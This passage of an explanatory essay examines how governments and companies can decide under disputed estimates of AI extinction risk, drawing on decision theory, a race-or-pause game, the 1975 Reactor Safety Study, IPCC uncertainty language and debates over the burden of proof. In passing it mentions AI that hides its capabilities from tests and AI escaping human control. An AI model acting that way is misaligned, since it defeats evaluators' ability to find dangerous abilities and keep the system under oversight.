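A *q* of one in a billion makes no noticeable difference to the threshold, while a *q* of 1% raises it from 14.3% to 15.6%, and 5% raises it to 20.7%. But this calculation uses probabilities, which the cautious rules were supposed to avoid, and people may disagree about the pandemic as much as they do about AI.

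Sunstein accepted a narrower version of the precautionary principle for potential catastrophes to which people can't assign probabilities, provided that they also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. AI may well qualify, but by his argument we would still have to ask whether slowing its development could lead to something just as bad.

### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can also lead to very bad choices when an enormous loss has a tiny probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky called his example of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But however small a probability you give the threat, the expected loss is more than five dollars if the number of victims is large enough.

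The effect depends on how many lives are at stake. Kent, whose objection to the collider assessments rested on present lives, also estimated the loss if future people are counted. A 2 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth then means an expected loss of very roughly 10 trillion lives, which implies about 5 × 10¹⁷ future people. A project with one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction would save 0.008 lives on average if we count only the eight billion people alive today, but 500,000 if we count Kent's future people. Once future people are included, almost any such project looks worth funding.

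Kent thinks we should check several things before relying on such a product of probability and impact. We need good reason to think that the probability is at least as high as claimed, and a limit on the size of the impact. We also have to look for other hypotheses with equally large expected effects, because we don't have enough money to act on them all. He applies these checks to his own proposal to fund research into physics beyond quantum theory, where a discovery might transform AI. He says the case for funding would survive even if his probabilities were 1,000 times too high, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging forces us to scale down the impact drastically. That caveat is fair, because a conclusion that stays the same when the probability changes 1,000-fold depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

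Most estimates of the chance of AI extinction are too high for concern about it to be a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes apply that label to all such concern. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260, and people buy insurance against smaller risks. Jones's calculation also doesn't depend on the value of future generations. The label fits better if someone justifies a particular project by multiplying a minute chance that it will matter by the value of the entire future.

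### The value of waiting

Besides trading some benefits for safety, slowing down can give people time to find out whether AI is dangerous. Suppose a short delay lowers the score by three points and ends with a perfectly reliable test. If AI is safe, developers continue and score 97. If it is dangerous, they slow down and score 57. The expected value of waiting is then 97 − 40*p*. Waiting is better than continuing at once if *p* is above 5%, and better than slowing down for good if *p* is below 70%.

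The test means that everyone with a *p* between 5% and 70% should agree to wait, whereas only people with a *p* above 14% should have wanted to slow down without it. Economists call the gain from waiting option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. It arises because continuing may be irreversible. If people could undo a catastrophe, they could continue and see what happens.

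The benefit of waiting shrinks quickly if the test is unreliable. If it detects only half of dangerous systems, waiting is best only when *p* is between 10% and 17.5%. If it detects none, the delay loses three points and brings no benefit.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study a gradual version of this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, industries can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

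Society learns simply because time passes without a disaster. In the authors' example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen eventually, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After *t* years without one, the odds that it is still to come are

0.25 × *e*^(−0.05*t*)

so the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The authors assume that half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times what those industries produce. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best plan is for no industry to adopt it for about 18 years, and for all of them to have done so after a little over 40.

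If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, the first industries should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait for nearly 60. A faster-growing technology should take longer to spread because it would also do more damage, and because most of its benefits lie in the distant future, so people lose little by waiting. Industries where the damage would be less than the output should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

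Private companies would move faster than the best plan calls for, because they bear only part of the damage. This may be the most reliable result, since it doesn't depend on the exact probability of disaster. Companies and the public could agree on every number in the model and still disagree about when to start.

The dates are much less reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they say their conclusions should be interpreted cautiously. Their model also works only if the new technology improves by less than 4% a year, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from superintelligence. Above all, they assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover the dangers of AI only by building and using it, they would learn little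 during a complete halt. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early experiments in a few industries might be worthwhile in that case.

Waiting can also permanently close off options. A patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a later cure, and a careful country that loses its lead may never regain it. Anyone who argues from irreversibility has to count these losses as well as the damage that AI might do.

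### Plans that hold up in many futures

When probabilities are disputed, robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and change the plan to cope with them. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most of the futures they test, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

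We can do this by hand for the plan of waiting for a test, assuming developers continue whenever the test finds nothing. The table shows how many points the plan gains or loses compared with continuing at once or slowing down, whichever is better.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Test catches 20% of dangerous systems | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −2.6 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
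| 10% | −1.8 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 25% | −7.5 | −3.0 | +3.0 |

With a good test, the plan loses at most 1.4 points in these futures. Continuing at once loses 7.5 points if the danger is 25%, and slowing down loses 7.9 if it is 3%. The plan fails badly only if the danger is high and the test is poor, because developers then trust a clean result that is weak evidence of safety. An analyst would change the plan, perhaps by first trying the test on systems that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. If the test missed most of them, developers would slow down even after a clean result.

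Researchers can measure how well a test works on such systems without knowing the odds of extinction, which is an advantage over arguing about p(doom). But the result may not carry over to a superintelligence that tries to hide what it can do. The method also covers only the futures somebody thought to include. A plan that fails in 5% of the simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of failing, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. People still have to judge which failures to take seriously, so disputes about probability may return then.

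### When a rival also has to choose

A government's best choice may depend on what other governments do. Many critics of a ban on superintelligence say that it would be good for everyone but that each country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to argue that a country wouldn't necessarily gain by breaking the ban.

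In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of losing control if that country wins. Losing control harms both countries. *C* is the size of that harm relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a *C* of 10 means that losing control is ten times as bad as winning safely is good.

Take two equally advanced countries in a contest where the winner gets everything. With the authors' lower value for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give the following results:

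- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

In the middle case, the countries need trust more than self-sacrifice, because neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. If one country is well ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses while the other races to catch up. Pausing becomes attractive at a lower *C* if the loser also gets some of the benefits, or if it is less clear what building superintelligence would take.

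The 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys, and governments may disagree with it. Suppose losing control is 100 times as bad as winning is good, and racing brings the same gain in speed as before. By the same formulas, each country should then agree to a mutual pause if the risk from racing is above about 0.4%, and should pause whatever the other does if it is above about 1.7%. If we read the tournament's estimates as the risk from racing, the superforecasters' 0.38% is almost exactly at the lower threshold, and the AI experts' 3% is above both.

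But a country that "pauses" in this model can still win, and its superintelligence would then be perfectly safe. The model therefore compares reckless development with slow, completely safe development, which makes pausing more attractive than a real ban would be. A country that gave up superintelligence would get none of the benefits, while one that merely slowed down might still lose control.

The paper also argues that governments have come to see losing control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts the harm above one of the thresholds. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban. That affiliation doesn't affect whether the mathematics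 is correct, but it might have influenced the choice of assumptions. One assumption is that both countries know how bad losing control would be. If each has its own estimate and can't see the other's, they may race even when both would prefer a mutual pause, because each expects the other to race.

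## How governments and institutions act on disputed risks

Governments had to act on disputed odds of catastrophe long before anyone proposed banning superintelligence. In the early 1970s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. But no commercial plant in the country had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so the officials had no accident rate to cite.

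### Odds for a meltdown

The Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to calculate the odds from the reliability of a reactor's parts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer found the plan persuasive but worrying, and wondered whether they dared to try it. Sixty people worked on it for three years. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulating reactors.

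The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, even where nobody had seen a whole system fail.

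Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, and they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the core melts once in 10 million years. But if one time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a fire in a cable they share, also stops both pumps, a meltdown is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common cause failure. It has the same effect as correlated errors in Carlsmith's six steps.

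Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, they calculated a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year, and a one in a million chance of an accident that quickly killed at least 1,000 people. They pointed out that a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people by hitting a US population centre. They thought their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

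By then US plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate had been one in 67 per reactor-year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time. The operating record could therefore rule out rates much higher than one in 67. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than one in 67, so the rest of the case for safety depended on the diagrams and the numbers in them.

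### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members ranged from an expert at the power industry's research institute to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that its margins of error were much too narrow. Lewis later said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had understated the risk itself.

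The reviewers had found that the study made reactors look too safe by dealing poorly with common cause failures, and too dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done at the Browns Ferry plant. The data were often thin, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They also noted that nobody can prove a list of possible accidents complete, so an analyst can only give reasonable assurance that the missing ones matter little.

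Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They accepted subjective probabilities in the calculations if the experts supplying them knew enough to make them credible. Where neither data nor expertise was good enough, they still recommended drawing the trees to see how an accident could unfold, but "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". Von Hippel was more sceptical and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

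The power industry's research institute disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's numbers were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four. The experts agreed on nearly everything else about the study.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and announced that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told staff not to use the study's numbers as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but they could still use them to compare alternative designs (NRC, 1979).

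A comparison of two risks can be accurate even when both estimates are wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a meltdown risk of one in 20,000 for one reactor design and one in 40,000 for another. If poor data on valves make both figures ten times too low, the second design still has half the risk of the first. The comparison fails only if the error affects the two designs differently, for example if the engineers left out fires and the second design is more vulnerable to them.

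Two months later, much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If US plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time. A rate ten times higher would have implied an 18% chance, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about nine to one. But the study had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, the historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, and both contributed to the accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid too little attention to these findings.

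The accident revived the method, and Wellock thinks it became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. A similar analysis of AI could help people find weak safeguards and compare ways of strengthening them, even if nobody believed its overall estimate. But it would less often meet Lewis's conditions for using numbers, because Rasmussen had years of records on pumps and valves, while Carlsmith had nothing comparable for any of his six steps.

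The reviewers were hardest on the study's summary, the part that the public and politicians mostly read. They found that it understated the uncertainty and the possible harm, and that people had misused it to argue that the risk was acceptable. The NRC ordered its staff to include the review with any future copies they sent out. No similar rule applies to p(doom) estimates, which usually circulate without even their authors' caveats.

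### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, keeps the probability of an outcome separate from the quality of the evidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) gave IPCC authors two scales. The likelihood scale translates probabilities into words, so that "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as another probability.

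The IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, uses both scales. Its 2021 report gives a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The "very likely" range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. A planner can see that the chance of a value outside the "very likely" range is at most 10%, and that the evidence is weaker at the top of the range, where the most dangerous values lie. A single probability of exceeding 5°C would not show how strong the evidence is.

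Mastrandrea and colleagues also explain when authors should give no probability at all:

| What the evidence supports | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or hard to measure | The amount of evidence and agreement, but no confidence level |
| The direction or rough size of an effect | A confidence level if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
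| A probability | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Under these rules, authors may base a likelihood on expert opinion only if they have high confidence in it. Extinction by superintelligence would almost certainly belong in the first row. An author who followed the guidance might write "limited evidence, low agreement" and then describe what would have to happen for the outcome to be good or bad. The author could report the AI Impacts median of 10% as a finding about researchers' opinions, but not about the risk itself. The guidance also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and Irving's 50%, which he got by averaging a range he couldn't narrow, comes close to doing that.

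The guidance does encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large or irreversible effects, in words if they have no numbers. According to Carbon Brief, the 2021 report found that rapid melting of the Antarctic ice sheet "cannot be ruled out". A coastal city can prepare for that without a probability, although it still has to decide how much to spend.

The IPCC also avoids forecasting what governments will do. It calculates the effects of five emissions scenarios without assessing how likely each one is. By the end of the century, for example, average yearly rainfall over land is likely to rise by 0–5% if emissions are very low and by 1–13% if they are very high. A report on AI risk could similarly give separate estimates for a world with strict regulation and a world with none. Readers could then see how much of a disagreement was about AI and how much was about what governments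 will do.

### How readers understand the words

The IPCC defines its probability terms, but most readers don't use its definitions. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the psychologist Budescu (2016) describes a study in which people read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. He and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even though they had its table of definitions.

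One sentence described more frequent heatwaves and heavy rain as "very likely", meaning a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took it to mean around 70%. Readers make the opposite mistake with small probabilities, and may take "very unlikely" to mean a considerably larger risk than the author intended. Replacing a p(doom) of 1% with those words could therefore make people more alarmed.

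Putting the numbers next to the words raised the share of interpretations matching the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most interpretations still did not match. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the official meanings than British readers did. Budescu recommends printing a range with each phrase and changing the definitions to fit the way people use the words.

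The words are also too coarse for the dispute about AI. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, so it would include both the superforecasters' 0.38% and a risk of one in a million. A government might sensibly pay for a precaution against the first but not the second. For small risks of enormous harm, an author needs to give both the number and the quality of the evidence. Lohn's additional questions are meant to reveal roughly the latter.

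### Tests in place of a probability

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This seems to require p(doom) or something like it, although the Act doesn't require regulators to multiply the two. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should estimate both for the most serious dangers, but they can use words such as "unlikely" if they can't calculate a percentage. They should also define levels of risk in advance, based on what a model can do.

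The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of futures in which AI progress could slow down by 2030, continue at its present rate or become much faster. The authors say this uncertainty leaves governments with an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out not to work, but those that wait for firm evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

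AI companies have tried to get around disputes over the odds of catastrophe by setting capability thresholds. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help, and decides beforehand which precautions to take if a model has them. Its staff then test whether the model has those abilities instead of estimating the odds.

Testing doesn't entirely remove the need for probabilities, because a test can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose one model in five has such an ability and the test detects it 80% of the time, with no false alarms. Of every 100 models, the test catches 16 and passes 84, four of which are dangerous. A model that passes still has almost a 5% chance of being dangerous. The company has to decide whether that is low enough, and its decision should depend on how much harm the model could do.

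In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical. It did so without first showing that the model was dangerous or estimating the odds of a disaster. This standard is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it suits cases where the burden of the precaution is small compared with the possible harm.

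But "cannot rule out" needs a limit, because no finite number of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability. If OpenAI applied the phrase literally, it could never release anything. If it restricts a model whenever the remaining doubt exceeds 5%, it is using a probability. That probability concerns one ability of one model, though, so it is easier to check than a probability of extinction. The public may also reasonably question the choice of 5%, since the company that sets the threshold profits from the model.

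### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue on Normal Tech that a government that restricts people because of a forecast of AI extinction must be able to explain the forecast to them. They contrast this with a tip on the Kentucky Derby, which the tipster doesn't have to explain because people can ignore it. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

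Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on openly releasing AI models for anyone to download and use. The ban would demand a large sacrifice from some companies and researchers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the government could not show those people why they should make it. They don't object to private companies using the same forecasts or scholars studying them. They also ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, such as when a government prepares for job losses.

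The principle is attractive, but it doesn't clearly favour leaving AI companies alone. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries, including people who never agreed to it. If the government allows this because it believes the risk is tiny, it is also relying on a belief that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

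Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of justifying their numbers, including against the charge that the numbers are too high. They therefore don't examine why forecasts might be too low. This makes sense if doing nothing is the neutral choice, which their critics dispute.

Critics also need a standard of evidence. If the possibility of disaster were enough, anyone could demand a ban by describing something frightening, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments rightly don't spend much effort on alien invasions. A workable standard would require more than an imaginable story but less than a proven probability. The IPCC's questions about evidence and agreement may be a better starting point than p(doom), because officials can explain the answers to the public.

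Another reader commented that nobody on either side has a clear baseline for judging how much a policy lowers the risk. Climate scientists can calculate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. But AI companies work on making their systems reliable and controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. This makes it hard to say what the risk would be without any safety work, or whether someone's p(doom) assumes that such work will continue.

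### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who thought that uncertainty could support either side agreed, but asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. To show how the two tests differ, the invented scores below rate how much better or worse each policy is than doing nothing.

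| Policy | Risk is negligible | Risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious AI accidents | +1 | +3 |
| Government subsidises faster development | +10 | −40 |
| Government slows development down | −10 | +60 |

Reporting accidents passes both Narayanan and Kapoor's test and the reader's added test, so people who disagree completely about p(doom) could support it together. Subsidising development passes only the first test, and slowing development passes only the second.

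But passing both tests doesn't make a policy sufficient. If the risk is high, accident reports gain three points, while slowing down would have gained 60. A government that adopted only measures nobody could object to would do well if AI turned out to be fairly safe and very badly if it didn't. It can reduce this problem by also using the reports to decide when to do more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, although they reject restrictions on development. However, some evidence might not appear until the disaster happens.

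In a preface that Normal Tech published in October 2026, they add that talk of p(doom) makes existential risk and superintelligence too central to AI safety, at the expense of other work. They say they are writing for the policymakers who hear these numbers, and are not trying to stop safety advocates from using them.

### Putting the burden on developers

The Statement on Superintelligence reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof, since its ban would last until developers had both public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Neither condition includes a probability. The requirement for public support resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's concern for legitimacy, but the public would have to consent to the risk rather than to the restriction.

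The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose everyone agreed that society should accept at most a 1% chance of extinction. With estimates ranging from 0.38% to 25%, nobody could prove that the true risk was above or below that limit. Companies would therefore carry on if people who want restrictions had to prove the risk was too high, and stop if the companies had to prove it was low enough. New research would change the outcome only if it was strong enough to persuade nearly everyone.

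In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban some research and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored buildings.

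Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so their proposed agreement sets a low limit. Training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the limit would allow, so this caution would stop companies from training models of a size that people already use. They also acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, might leak sensitive information and could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course helps those governments more.

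They defend these costs by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They write that other industries, such as nuclear power, take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 10% comes from surveys, which they think policymakers should ignore.

However, the comparison with other industries doesn't depend on the risk being exactly 10%. If a risk hundreds of times smaller than 10% justifies strict precautions, so does the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is only about 26 times smaller. This supports strict precautions, but not necessarily a halt. The NRC let reactors keep running after it rejected the only estimate of their overall risk, while inspectors and engineers kept looking for the parts most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues would answer that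 humanity can learn from a reactor accident but might not survive a mistake with superintelligence.
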